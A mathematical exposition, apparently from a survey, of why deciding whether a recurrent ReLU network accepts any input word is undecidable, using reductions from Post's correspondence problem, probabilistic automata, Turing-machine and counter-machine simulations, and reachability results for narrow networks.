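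Most papers credit the undecidability of PFA emptiness to Azaria Paz, whose 1971 monograph contains a proof. Rote traces the result to a 1969 paper by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, which Paz reproduced and acknowledged in the bibliographical notes. Nasu and Honda credited other Japanese researchers with the key ideas for the equality test and the shrinking probability. The two-state automaton appears in the 1963 paper in which Michael Rabin introduced PFAs, and Rabin credited it to E. F. Moore.

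The "equal" result is also commonly misattributed to Alberto Bertoni, who built the half-and-half combination in 1975 for a different purpose. Bertoni wanted to know whether the values of words come arbitrarily close to 1/2, and used PCP instances that never have a solution, so the answer to the "equal" question is always no for those instances.

Nasu and Honda's equality test mixes three automata with values p₁p₂, 1 - p₁² and 1 - p₂² in proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The result is 1/2 - (p₁ - p₂)²/4, which differs from Gimbert and Oualhadj's formula only by the constant 1/4. Rote considers the later two-step version easier to understand, though a straightforward implementation needs 16 states instead of 13.

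### From automaton to network

A PFA keeps a list h of probabilities, one for each state, and on the letter c it replaces h by P_c h, where P_c is the matrix of transition probabilities for c. The letter cannot choose the matrix in an RNN, so Bollig pairs states with letters, as in Minsky's construction. The unit for state q and letter c holds the probability of being in state q if c was the last letter, and 0 otherwise. Its update rule is

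h'(q, c) = ReLU(S + x_c - 1).

Here S is the probability that the automaton moves to q if it reads c now. It is the sum of the old hidden values weighted by the entries of P_c. If the letter is c, then x_c is 1 and the unit stores S. Otherwise, the argument of ReLU is S - 1, which is at most 0 because S is a probability, so the unit stores 0. W is the sum of the transition matrices, in which each letter now has its own rows.

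For the running example, the half-and-half automaton has four states, so the network has eight hidden units. It starts with 1/2 in the low state of each translation, which takes the place of the coin toss. (The starting probabilities can sit in the units for either letter.)

| Hidden unit | Start | After a | After ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| First translation low, letter a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| First translation high, letter a | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
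| Second translation low, letter a | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Second translation high, letter a | 0 | 3/8 | 0 |
| First translation low, letter b | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| First translation high, letter b | 0 | 0 | 7/16 |
| Second translation low, letter b | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Second translation high, letter b | 0 | 0 | 7/16 |

The accepting states are "high" for the first translation and "low" for the second. Their probabilities add up to 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 after a, and to 7/16 + 1/16 = 1/2 after ab, as before. When the network reads b, the second unit in the table has the argument 3/8 - 1 = -5/8, so its ReLU output is 0.

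The output layer sums the units for accepting states and adds a bias so that the automaton's threshold θ maps to an output of 1/2. The bias is -θ for a sigmoid output, since the sigmoid equals 1/2 at 0, and 1/2 - θ for a ReLU output.

This proves Theorem 2. The reduction takes a PCP instance, builds the automaton whose value is q(1 - q), and turns it into a ReLU network with output bias 1/4. The network for the running example has 16 × 2 = 32 hidden units. Its output is 15/64 + 16/64 = 31/64 for the words a and b, and exactly 1/2 for ab. The other two automata give the same result for "equal" (with output bias 0) and "above" (with output bias 3/8).

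### A direct reduction

The values of a ReLU network's hidden units do not have to be probabilities, and ReLU can compute an absolute value. Using both facts, we can encode PCP in a network without going through an automaton.

For each translation i and each letter c, the network has a hidden unit u(i, c), which starts at 0. Let v_i be the sum of all the units for translation i, and let k and r be the length and reversed binary value of the code of c under translation i. The update rule is

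u'(i, c) = ReLU(2^-k v_i + r + x_c - 1).

The sum v_i is always below 1. Since r is a binary fraction with k digits, it is at most 1 - 2^-k, so 2^-k v_i + r is below 1 whenever v_i is. The unit for the letter just read stores this number, and the other units for the same translation have a negative argument and become 0. The new v_i is therefore 2^-k v_i + r, as in the two-state automaton. After any word, v₁ and v₂ encode its two translations in reverse.

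Two more units, both starting at 0, compare the translations:

d₊' = ReLU(v₁ - v₂)

d₋' = ReLU(v₂ - v₁)

At least one of them is always 0, and their sum is the distance between v₁ and v₂ *before* the network reads the current letter. The network therefore needs one extra step after a solution to compare v₁ and v₂. A special end letter could provide this step, but any letter will do.

The comparison also succeeds after the first letter of every word, since v₁ and v₂ are both 0 at the start. To exclude this case, a last unit s starts at 2 and follows the rule s' = ReLU(s - 1), so it is 1 after the first letter and 0 from then on. The output is

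y = ReLU(1/2 - d₊ - d₋ - s).

It never exceeds 1/2, and it equals 1/2 exactly when the word consists of a nonempty solution of the PCP instance followed by one more letter. In the running example, the network accepts the word aba because ab is a solution.

| Letters read | v₁ | v₂ | d₊ + d₋ | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
| a | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 7/8 | 7/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
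| aba | 15/16 | 31/32 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The same network works for "at least" and "equal", because its largest possible output is 1/2. For "above", we add a unit e that starts at 1 and follows the rule e' = ReLU(2^(-K) e), and we include e in the argument of the output. K is again the length of the longest code. After T letters, e is 2^(-KT). If the translations of the first T - 1 letters differ, the distance between v₁ and v₂ is at least 2^(-K(T-1)), which is more than e, so the output is below 1/2. For a solution, the output is above 1/2. For example, it is 1/2 + 1/64 for the word aba. One-letter words still have output 0, since s is 1 and e is at most 1/2.

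An instance with m letters gives a network with 2m + 3 hidden units, or 2m + 4 with the shrinking unit, compared with 16m for the network built from the automaton. The running example needs 7 units instead of 32. Since PCP is undecidable for five letters, non-emptiness is undecidable even for ReLU networks with 13 hidden units.

### One network with fixed weights

These reductions map each PCP instance to a network with different weights. Something must vary between instances, because a single yes-or-no question is always decidable, but the weights can stay fixed if the starting state varies.

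In the 2025 paper, Rote describes two strings by six numbers: the constant 1, the values v and w of the strings as decimal fractions, and the products v², w² and vw. Adding a new pair of codes to the strings changes these six numbers by a linear rule, so each letter becomes a six-by-six matrix. A linear combination of the six numbers gives -(v - w)², which is 0 for a solution and negative otherwise. Rote adds a small shrinking term that makes the result positive for solutions and negative for all other words. Because the result is never 0, the theorem holds for both "at least" and "above". Turning the matrices into tables of probabilities requires a seventh state.

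To fix the matrices, Rote uses PCP instances that Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues published in 2005. These instances have seven letters, and each shortest solution begins with one particular letter, ends with another, and uses neither anywhere else. Halava, Harju and Hirvensalo noticed in 2007 that every code in these instances can be fixed except one code of the opening letter. Rote applies the opening letter in advance and stores the result in the starting probabilities, so the matrices for the other six letters are fixed.

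The result is a single PFA with seven states and six letters for which no algorithm can decide, given the starting probabilities, whether some word has a value above 1/7. The paper's abstract gives five letters, but the theorem and its proof use six. Bollig's construction turns this automaton into a ReLU network with 7 × 6 = 42 hidden units and output bias 1/2 - 1/7 = 5/14. Rote's other variants also translate into small networks.

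| What varies between instances | States | Letters | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| Starting probabilities, with two letters | 28 | 2 | 56 |
| Output weights | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Starting and transition probabilities | 7 | 4 | 28 |

In the third row, the recurrent part of the network, including its starting state, is fixed, and only the output layer's weights differ between instances.

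The direct reduction gives an even smaller fixed network. We take the same seven-letter instances and again apply the opening letter in advance, so the starting state contains its two codes as v₁ and v₂. Because the closing letter is used only once and its codes are fixed, the comparing units can replace v₁ - v₂ with the difference that would result if the closing letter came next. The input alphabet then has only the five remaining letters. The unit s is no longer needed, because a word with nothing between the opening and closing letters is a valid candidate. The network therefore has 5 × 2 + 2 = 12 hidden units, with fixed weights and biases.

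For this network, no algorithm can decide from an arbitrary hidden state whether some continuation of the input leads to an output of at least 1/2. This limits runtime monitoring, where a program checks a running network and should raise an alarm when a bad output becomes possible. No monitor for this network can always be right, even if its designer has unlimited time to study the weights beforehand.

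Volker Claus proved in 1981 that emptiness is decidable for PFAs with two states. The cases between two states and Rote's six or seven remain open. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that emptiness is also decidable for automata with one probabilistic transition, but undecidable for automata with two.

### Undecidability with a wide margin

The networks built from PCP can come very close to the threshold without reaching it. If the running example had only the letter a, the direct reduction would give a network that accepts nothing. After n + 1 letters, for n at least 1, its output would be

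1/2 - (2^-n - 4^-n),

which approaches 1/2, as in the one-unit network from the introduction. This suggests that undecidability might depend on tiny differences that no engineer cares about, and that an algorithm might succeed if it were allowed to make mistakes near the threshold.

In 1989, Anne Condon and Richard Lipton used ideas of Rūsiņš Freivalds to sketch a different proof that rules this out. It starts from machines with a finite program and two counters, which they can increase, decrease and compare with 0. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine halts. Condon and Lipton's automaton reads a word meant to record a complete run of the machine, with each counter value written as a block of repeated letters. An ordinary finite automaton can check everything about this record except whether the block lengths change correctly from one step to the next.

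The automaton uses coin tosses to compare the lengths. In Rote's version, it tosses four coins as it reads two blocks of lengths i and j. It tosses the first coin 2i times, the second 2j times, and the other two i + j times each. It only has to remember which coins have always come up heads. If i = j, all four coins are tossed equally often, so both pairs are equally likely to produce an unbroken run of heads. If i and j differ, one coin in the first pair is tossed less often than the others, which makes an unbroken run more likely in that pair. The automaton also compares i and j modulo 12 to detect small differences. As a result, a wrong length produces evidence of an error at least 2^11 times as often as evidence of equality.

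Such evidence is very rare, so the input must repeat the record many times. The automaton accepts as soon as every comparison within one copy indicates equality. It rejects if the input ends first, or if it first reads ten copies in which every comparison indicates an error. If the machine halts, a word with enough copies has a value above 0.99; otherwise, every word has a value of at most 0.01.

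Bollig's construction turns this automaton into a ReLU network that outputs the automaton's value. Either some word has an output above 0.99, or every word has an output of at most 0.01, and no algorithm can always tell which. The problem is therefore undecidable even if the algorithm is allowed to answer wrongly whenever the largest output lies between 0.01 and 0.99.

The number of states in Condon and Lipton's automaton depends on the machine and can be very large. Gimbert and Oualhadj found a way to widen the margin of any PFA while only roughly doubling its size. If an automaton processes a word n times, the chance that all the runs accept is (p/(1 - p))^n times the chance that all of them reject, where p is the word's value. As n increases, this ratio grows without limit if p is above 1/2, and otherwise never exceeds 1. Rote's 2025 paper states the method in a general form that turns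 an automaton with d states into one with 2d + 3 states and two extra letters. Applied to Rote's automata with six states and four letters, it gives 15 states and six letters, so 90 hidden units are enough for an undecidable problem with a margin as wide as we like.

The wide margin applies only to the largest output. When the machine halts, words with too few copies of the record can have outputs close to 1/2, so the threshold is not isolated.

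### No bound on the shortest accepted word

Trying every word in turn semi-decides non-emptiness for ReLU networks, but by Theorem 2 no algorithm semi-decides emptiness.

Theorem 2 also implies that no algorithm can compute how long the search has to continue. Suppose a program could compute, for every ReLU network, a number B such that the network accepts a word of at most B letters if it accepts any word at all. We could then decide non-emptiness by running the network on every word of at most B letters, which contradicts the theorem. For Heaviside networks, 2^n is such a bound.

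No computable function of a ReLU network's size bounds the length of its shortest accepted word. If N is the number of digits needed to write down the network, there are networks whose shortest accepted word has more than 2^N letters, and others where it has more than 2^(2^N). For the network with 12 hidden units and fixed weights, no computable function of the number of digits in its starting state bounds this length either.

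The words have to be this long because a solution of the PCP instance records every step of a program's run, and the network only accepts words that contain this record. A short program can run for an extremely long time before it halts.

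## Undecidability without informative input: simulating machines

In the networks built from PCP, the input word encodes a candidate solution, and the network only checks it. A ReLU network can also carry out the whole computation itself, with the input determining only how many steps it runs. If the alphabet has a single letter a, words differ only in length, and every letter adds the same constant vector to the update. Reading a word of T letters therefore means running the network for T steps from its starting state, and the language is non-empty exactly when the output reaches 1/2 at some point in one infinite run. Deciding whether this happens is PSPACE-complete for Heaviside networks, as Sharma and Srivastava proved, but undecidable for ReLU networks.

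We cannot prove this by reduction from PCP, because PCP is easy when there is only one letter. If the two codes of the letter a are u and v, a word of n letters translates to u repeated n times and v repeated n times, which are equal only if u = v. The proof uses the halting problem instead. Given a program and its data, we build a network that simulates the program step by step. One hidden unit stays at 0 while the program runs and switches to 1 when it halts.

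### A stack in one number

The usual formal model of a program is a Turing machine. It has a finite set of control states and an unlimited tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, the machine reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, moves the head one cell left or right, and changes state. If we cut the tape at the head, each half is a stack, a list in which only the top symbol can be read, added or removed. Moving the head right removes a symbol from the right stack and adds one to the left stack.

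The control states fit into 0/1 units, as in a Heaviside network, but a stack has no maximum size. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, store it in the digits of a single hidden value. Their units use the saturated-linear function, written σ here, which clips its argument to the interval from 0 to 1. The code of a stack is a fraction in base 4, with the top symbol first after the point. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, and the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1. If the symbols from the top down are b₁, b₂, …, b_k, the code is

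q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2b_k + 1)/4^k,

and the empty stack has the code 0. Each stack operation then takes one short formula.

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q - 2) |
| Test for a nonempty stack (1 if nonempty) | σ(4q) |
| Push the symbol b | q/4 + (2b + 1)/4 |
| Pop the top symbol b | 4q - 2b - 1 |

A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it has the code 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Pushing a 0 moves the old digits one place to the right and puts the digit 1 in front, which gives 13/64 + 1/4 = 29/64. To pop this 0, the network first reads it. Since 4 × 29/64 - 2 = -3/16, σ returns 0, the correct top symbol. The pop then gives 4 × 29/64 - 1 = 13/16, the code before the push. The table continues until the stack is empty.

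| After | Stack, top first | q | Nonempty test | Top symbol read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1, 0 | 13/16 | 1 | 1 |
| push 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 29/64 | 1 | 0 |
| pop | 1, 0 | 13/16 | 1 | 1 |
| pop | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| pop | empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unused digits 0 and 2 make these tests possible. If the top symbol is 0, the code lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, the code lies between 3/4 and 1. No code falls between 1/2 and 3/4, so the function σ(4q - 2) can rise from 0 to 1 there. Ordinary binary has no such gap. The strings 01, 011, 0111 and so on have values that approach 1/2, and the string 1 has the value 1/2. A function that reads the first binary digit must therefore jump at 1/2, but σ and ReLU are continuous. The networks built from PCP can use binary because they only add bits to a string and compare two strings, without reading any bits back. Leaving out the digit 0 also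 distinguishes the empty stack from a stack of 0s.

### Branching without multiplication

The network has to apply the push formula at some steps and the pop formula at others, depending on the machine's situation. Multiplying each candidate result by a control bit would do this, but an RNN only adds up weighted values before it applies the activation function. In the 1980s Jordan Pollack built a universal network that used products, and he conjectured that they were necessary. According to *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Siegelmann, 1993), many researchers accepted the conjecture for a time, and it motivated much of the work on networks with multiplicative connections.

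Siegelmann and Sontag refuted it with a simple identity. If r is a bit and q lies between 0 and 1, then

r × q = σ(q + r - 1).

For r = 1 the right-hand side is q, and for r = 0 the argument is at most 0. Products of several bits work the same way, so a unit can detect a particular combination of control state and stack symbols.

For example, let c be a control bit that is 1 if the network should pop a stack and 0 if it should leave the stack alone, and let b be the top symbol. The update

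q' = σ(σ(4q - 2b + 3c - 4) + σ(q - c))

does both. With q = 29/64, b = 0 and c = 1, the first inner term is 29/16 - 1 = 13/16, the second has a negative argument, and the result is the popped stack. With c = 0, the first inner term has the argument 29/16 - 4, which is negative, and the second leaves 29/64 unchanged. The large negative number switches off the branch that does not apply. In the full construction, each stack has four candidate values (unchanged, 0 pushed, 1 pushed, popped), three of which the control forces to 0, so their sum is the correct new value.

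### The universal network

A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other machine and its data, then imitates that machine. A network that simulates a universal machine can therefore run any program with one fixed set of weights. *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) described the first such network, which had fewer than 100,000 units. It stored data in unary, as a number of repetitions, which made it exponentially slower than the machine it imitated. The base-4 stacks removed this slowdown and reduced the network to 1,058 units, which update four times for each step of the machine.

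Siegelmann's thesis lowers the count to 886 neurons. This figure is based on a universal machine with two stacks and an estimated 84 control states. The estimate comes from a machine of Marvin Minsky's with seven states and four tape symbols.

| Purpose | Units |
|---|---|
| Control states | 84 |
| Detecting a state together with the readings of both stacks | 9 × 84 + 2 = 758 |
| Four candidate values for each stack, with their readings | 2 × 12 = 24 |
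| Current value and top symbol of each stack | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Receiving the input and delivering the output | 16 |

The factor is 9 because each stack can be empty, have a 0 on top or have a 1 on top. Siegelmann and Sontag repeat the figure of 886 in the 1995 journal version of their paper. Siegelmann calls the estimate very conservative. The units form two layers that alternate, so one step of the machine takes two updates. Siegelmann also merges the layers to get one update per step, but this version may need more than 50,000 units.

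Without the last row of the table, the network has 870 units and no input. The starting value of the first stack, a rational number, encodes the program and its data, and all other units start at 0. Kilian (1993) states that one choice of weights is enough to simulate any Turing machine by choosing the starting state. Instances of the halting problem therefore differ only in the first stack's starting value.

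### From clipped units to ReLU

The saturated-linear function is a difference of two ReLUs:

σ(x) = ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1).

At x = 5, this gives 5 - 4 = 1. To convert a network, we replace each unit with a pair, one computing ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(x - 1). Any unit that used the old value with weight w now uses the first of the pair with weight w and the second with weight -w. The ReLU network matches the original exactly at every step and has twice as many units, so 1,740 units are enough to simulate a universal machine.

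Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a ReLU network of this type with a halting unit and the one-letter alphabet. They assert without proof that the construction works for ReLU and, more generally, for any computable function that is linear between 0 and 1. The pairs of units prove the claim for ReLU, but the general claim is false for the identity function, which is also linear between 0 and 1. In a network of N identity units, each unit's value at a given step is a fixed linear combination of its previous N + 1 values, so a unit that stays at 0 for N + 1 steps stays at 0 forever and cannot signal the end of a long computation.

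If the ReLU network outputs the value of the halting unit, and that unit stays on once it switches on, the network accepts a word of T letters exactly when the program halts within the time that T updates simulate. An algorithm for non-emptiness would therefore solve the halting problem, so RNN-NonEmptiness(ReLU, ReLU) is undecidable even over a one-letter alphabet.

This proof shows that undecidability requires neither complicated languages nor outputs close to the threshold, which rules out two possible explanations of Theorem 2. The language here is either empty or consists of all words with at least some number of letters, so it is always regular. A finite automaton with one chain of states recognises it, but no algorithm can determine which automaton is correct. The halting unit is 0 or 1 after every word, so every output is at least 1/2 away from the threshold, whereas even the PFAs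 with a wide margin can give some words values near 1/2.

### Counters and integer weights

The base-4 code needs fractional weights, and the stored fractions become longer as the stacks grow. The code would not work with integer weights in saturated-linear units. Siegelmann shows that the units of such a network, started from 0, only take the values 0 and 1, so the network recognises a regular language. A ReLU unit's value has no upper limit, so the unit can count. This gives a second simulation that uses only small integer weights and is short enough to write out in full.

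A counter machine has a numbered list of instructions and a few counters that hold nonnegative integers. Besides "halt", it has two types of instruction. One adds 1 to a counter and goes to a given line. The other tests a counter, goes to one line if it is 0, and otherwise subtracts 1 and goes to another line. Minsky proved in 1961 that two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine. Two stacks can represent the machine's tape, and each stack can be written as a binary number, so a push doubles it (and may add 1) and a pop halves it. To double a counter, the machine empties it while adding 2 to a helper counter for every 1 it removes. The two stacks and the helper make three counters with values i, j and k, which can be stored in one counter as the number 2^i 3^j 5^k. The second counter then serves as the helper for multiplying and dividing by 2, 3 and 5. The simulation is extremely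 slow, but speed does not affect decidability.

In the network, each counter is one hidden unit, and each line of the program has a unit that is 1 when the program is at that line and 0 otherwise. The zero test for a counter c is

ReLU(1 - c),

which is 1 if c is 0, and 0 if c is 1 or more. The result matters only when the program is at a line that tests c. We therefore replace the 1 by the unit p for that line and store z = ReLU(p - c). This is 1 if the program is at the line and the counter is 0. The difference p - z is 1 if the program is at the line and the counter is positive.

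The following program moves the contents of the first counter to the second.

1. If c₁ is 0, go to line 3. Otherwise subtract 1 from c₁ and go to line 2.
2. Add 1 to c₂ and go to line 1.
3. Halt.

It becomes a network with six hidden units:

p₁' = ReLU(p₂)

p₂' = ReLU(p₁ - z)

p₃' = ReLU(p₃ + z)

c₁' = ReLU(c₁ - p₁ + z)

c₂' = ReLU(c₂ + p₂)

z' = ReLU(p₂ - (c₁ - p₁ + z))

The last rule subtracts the new value of c₁ from the new value of p₁, so z is ready when the program reaches line 1. If the first counter starts at 2, the run looks like this.

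| Letters read | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | c₁ | c₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With the output ReLU(p₃), the network accepts exactly the words with at least five letters. The argument of ReLU is negative only in the rule for z. All the other units would behave the same with the identity activation, so the network needs ReLU only for the zero test.

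The same construction works for any program and any number of counters. The network has one unit for each line, counter and test, and it makes one update for each instruction. All weights are whole numbers from -2 to 2, and all biases are 0. Non-emptiness for ReLU networks is therefore undecidable over a one-letter alphabet, even when the weights are restricted to these values.

The networks can also be small. In 1996 Ivan Korec published a universal machine with eight counters and 22 instructions, of which 13 are tests. A network that simulates it needs 22 + 1 + 13 + 8 = 44 hidden units, with one for each instruction, one for the halting line, an additional one for each test, and one for each counter. The weights are fixed integers, and only the starting values of the counters depend on the program to be simulated. The fixed network from the PCP reduction had 12 units, but needed an alphabet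 of five letters.

We can also ask whether a network running without informative input ever reaches a state that no longer changes. In Hopfield networks, which retrieve stored patterns, this final state is the answer to a query. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that, for saturated-linear networks, it is undecidable whether the network reaches such a state from a given starting state. The counter network gives the same result for ReLU. Its line units keep changing until the program halts, provided that no test sends the program back to that test's own line. Once the program halts, every unit keeps its value.

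In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, rounding can affect the stack simulation much sooner than the counter simulation. The format represents whole numbers exactly up to 2^53, and a counter grows by at most 1 per update, so a counter network that starts with small numbers runs for about nine quadrillion steps without rounding. A base-4 stack no longer fits exactly once it holds more than about 26 symbols.

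### Starting from a region

All these networks start from one known state. An engineer checking a controller often knows only a range for each starting value, and wants to know whether any start within these ranges leads to a forbidden state. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study this question for a feed-forward ReLU network N that maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four new ones and is applied repeatedly to its own output. An instance of their reachability problem consists of N, a starting region and a target region, and the question is whether some point of the starting region ever reaches the target. Linear inequalities with rational coefficients define both regions, so each region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Verification tools commonly use boxes, which have one interval for each coordinate.

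Convex regions are hard to combine with base-4 codes. The set of numbers whose digits are all 1 or 3 has gaps at every scale and total length zero, so almost no point in a box encodes a tape. The simulating network also moves the other points, in ways unrelated to the machine. If one of them enters the target region, the answer to the reachability question is yes even if the machine never halts.

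Adding layers that first turn every point of the starting region into a valid code does not help, because these layers would have to send the whole region to one code. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, which keeps a connected region connected, and the only connected sets of codes are single points. An approximate simulation does not help either. Every pop multiplies an error by 4, so an error of ε may grow to 4^k ε after k pops, and a fixed network cannot stay accurate for an unlimited time.

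Bournez and colleagues let the invalid points run and mark them. The first coordinate of their network holds the left half of the tape. The second holds the control state, in its first few digits, followed by the right half of the tape. The third is working space. The fourth is a flag that starts at 0 and becomes positive when the network meets an invalid digit. The check uses the function

err(u) = ReLU(1 - u) + ReLU(1/2 - |u - 5/2|),

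which is 0 if u lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and positive elsewhere between 0 and 4. If x is the code of a tape half, err(4x) is 0 exactly when x has a valid first digit. At each iteration, the network first replaces the flag by the maximum of its old value and the new errors, including one for an invalid control state, and then simulates a step of the machine. The flag can never go down. The target region contains only points with flag 0, so a marked point can never enter it.

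For example, 1/3 has the valid base-4 expansion 0.111…, and every check gives err(4/3) = 0. In base 4, 1/8 is 0.02. Its first check gives err(1/2) = 1/2, so the flag rises to 1/2 and stays at least that high.

A single iteration can check only the leading digits. Each move of the head brings a new digit to the front, so the network checks the tape as the machine reads it. It never checks digits that the machine does not reach, but these cannot affect the result, because if a point enters the target with flag 0, replacing all its unread digits by 1 gives a valid code with the same run.

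The difficulty of reachability then depends on the limit T on the number of iterations, and on how the instance states it.

| Limit on iterations | Reachability for networks of width 4 |
|---|---|
| T written in unary | NP-complete |
| T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

In unary, the number 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols, so the limit is never larger than the instance. We can therefore verify a yes answer by running the network from a suitable starting point. If the answer is yes, there is such a point with a short description, because once we know which ReLUs are active at each step of a successful run, the conditions on the starting point are linear inequalities, and solvable systems of this kind have rational solutions of moderate size. The problem is as hard as any in NP because the unknown tape can hold a candidate solution, such as a truth assignment for a logical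 formula, for the machine to check.

The number 1,000 takes only ten digits in binary, so the limit can be exponentially larger than the instance, and the machine has time to read an exponentially long tape. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, and is known to contain problems outside NP. Without a limit, the problem is equivalent to the halting problem. It is still semi-decidable, because an algorithm can try all rational starting points for longer and longer times.

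If the limit on the number of iterations is written in unary, we can also unroll the iterations into a single deep feed-forward network. Bournez and colleagues conclude that verifying one pass through a feed-forward ReLU network is NP-complete even if no layer has more than four units. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general, so the new result is that the problem stays hard even with such narrow layers.

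N has width 4 but many layers, and their number D grows with the program of the simulated machine. An RNN as defined in the introduction applies only one layer per update, so it would need more than four recurrent units to run N. We would give every layer its own hidden units, about 4D in total, and add a ring of D units to mark the updates at which an application of N is complete.

Verification takes polynomial time for width 1, and the case of width 2 is open. For width 3, a companion paper proves NP-completeness, but Bournez and colleagues claim the full table only for width 4. Their simulator has width 3 without the flag, which they use only to exclude invalid starting points. Their undecidability proof starts from a single valid code and so doesn't need the flag, which means that reachability from a single point is already undecidable at width 3. NEXP-completeness for a region at that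 width remains open.

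## Which features of an activation function matter

The Heaviside step function takes two values, is bounded and jumps at 0, while ReLU takes infinitely many values, is unbounded and is continuous. Other activation functions combine these features differently, so we can compare them to find out which features make non-emptiness undecidable. The weights also matter, because they determine which inputs the activation function receives.

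### Functions with finitely many values

If f takes only k values, all rational, then n hidden units have at most k^n joint states after the first letter, so the search used for Heaviside networks also works for f, whatever its shape. For example, f could clip its argument to [0, 1] and round the result to one decimal place, which leaves 11 values.

However, the algorithm must be able to compute f. Let c be a number whose digits no algorithm can compute, and let f be a step function that jumps at c instead of 0. Consider a network with output ReLU(h) and one hidden unit, which has bias b and no incoming weights. This network accepts some word exactly when b is at least c. If an algorithm could decide non-emptiness, we could use it to compute c to any precision by trying different values of b. So no such algorithm exists, even though every network of this type is a finite automaton.

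Rounding can give any activation function a finite range. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) uses this to explain why some papers call RNNs Turing-complete and others, which make different assumptions about arithmetic, equate them with finite automata. Even when numbers can take only finitely many values, the details of the arithmetic affect which regular languages a network can recognise. The paper studies networks in which each hidden unit feeds back only to itself, with a nonnegative weight. These networks can count modulo an even number, and so track parity, with unsigned integers but not in floating-point arithmetic.

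A continuous function with a finite range is constant, so every useful function of this kind has a jump. But jumps do not make the problem decidable. The function max(0, ⌊x⌋) jumps at every positive integer and equals ReLU on the integers. The counter networks that simulate programs have integer weights and states, so they behave the same with this function as with ReLU, and non-emptiness is undecidable for it too.

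### Bounded functions and integer weights

Non-emptiness is undecidable for the saturated-linear function σ, even though σ is bounded, because a network can store a stack in the digits of a fraction. A bound helps make non-emptiness decidable only if the weights are integers.

Suppose all weights and biases are integers, and let q be a common denominator of the starting values. Every argument of the activation function is then a multiple of 1/q, and remains one after clipping to the interval from 0 to 1. Each unit has at most q + 1 values, so the network is a finite automaton. Its state takes about n log q bits to store, so non-emptiness is in PSPACE, as for Heaviside networks. If the starting values are also integers, the saturated-linear function and the step are interchangeable, since σ(x) = H(x - 1) for every integer x. The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete.

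With ReLU, integer weights do not guarantee finitely many reachable values, because a unit can count upwards forever. A network can reach infinitely many values by subdividing a bounded interval, which requires fractional weights, or by letting values grow without limit, which requires an unbounded activation function. The following table shows whether non-emptiness is decidable when the starting values are rational.

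| Activation function | Integer weights and biases | Rational weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviside | decidable | decidable |
| Saturated-linear | decidable | undecidable |
| ReLU | undecidable | undecidable |
| Identity | at least as hard as an open problem | at least as hard as an open problem |

The identity function f(x) = x also produces infinitely many values, but nobody has shown that it makes non-emptiness undecidable. Infinitely many values may therefore not be enough for undecidability without some nonlinearity.

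### One kink is enough

Very little nonlinearity is needed if the weights are rational. Consider leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, here 1/10. For every x between -10 and 10,

ReLU(x) = (10/9) × (f(x) - f(x - 10) - 1).

At x = 4, the bracket is 4 + 0.6 - 1 = 3.6, and the result is 4. At x = -4, the bracket is -0.4 + 1.4 - 1 = 0. The input x - 10 always falls on the left-hand piece of f, so subtracting f(x - 10) cancels the slope to the left of the kink.

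The same method works for any function f that is straight on both sides of some rational point c, with different rational slopes s on the left and s' on the right. For x between -M and M,

ReLU(x) = (f(c + εx) - f(c + ε(x - M)) - sεM) / (ε(s' - s)),

provided that ε is small enough to keep both arguments on the two straight pieces. The behaviour of f further away from c is irrelevant.

A suitable M exists for every saturated-linear network because the hidden values lie between 0 and 1, so the weights and biases limit the size of every argument. A saturated-linear unit is the difference of two ReLUs, and each ReLU takes two units with activation f, so four units with activation f can replace each saturated-linear unit. These replacements turn the network that simulates a universal Turing machine into a network with activation f. Non-emptiness is therefore undecidable for leaky ReLU, the absolute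 value and every other function with such a kink, even over a one-letter alphabet.

### Imitating a step with ReLU

In the other direction, ReLU networks can imitate Heaviside networks exactly, provided that the input consists of letters. Each Heaviside unit then only ever receives finitely many different arguments, so there is a gap between 0 and the largest negative argument. If all the arguments are multiples of 1/D, for example, none of them lies strictly between -1/D and 0. For all these arguments,

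H(x) = ReLU(Dx + 1) - ReLU(Dx).

The right-hand side is 0 up to -1/D, rises linearly to 1 at 0, and stays at 1. The sloping part lies in the gap, so the network never uses it. In the parity network, every argument is an odd multiple of 1/2, so D = 2 works. An argument of -1/2 gives 0 - 0 = 0, and an argument of 1/2 gives 2 - 1 = 1.

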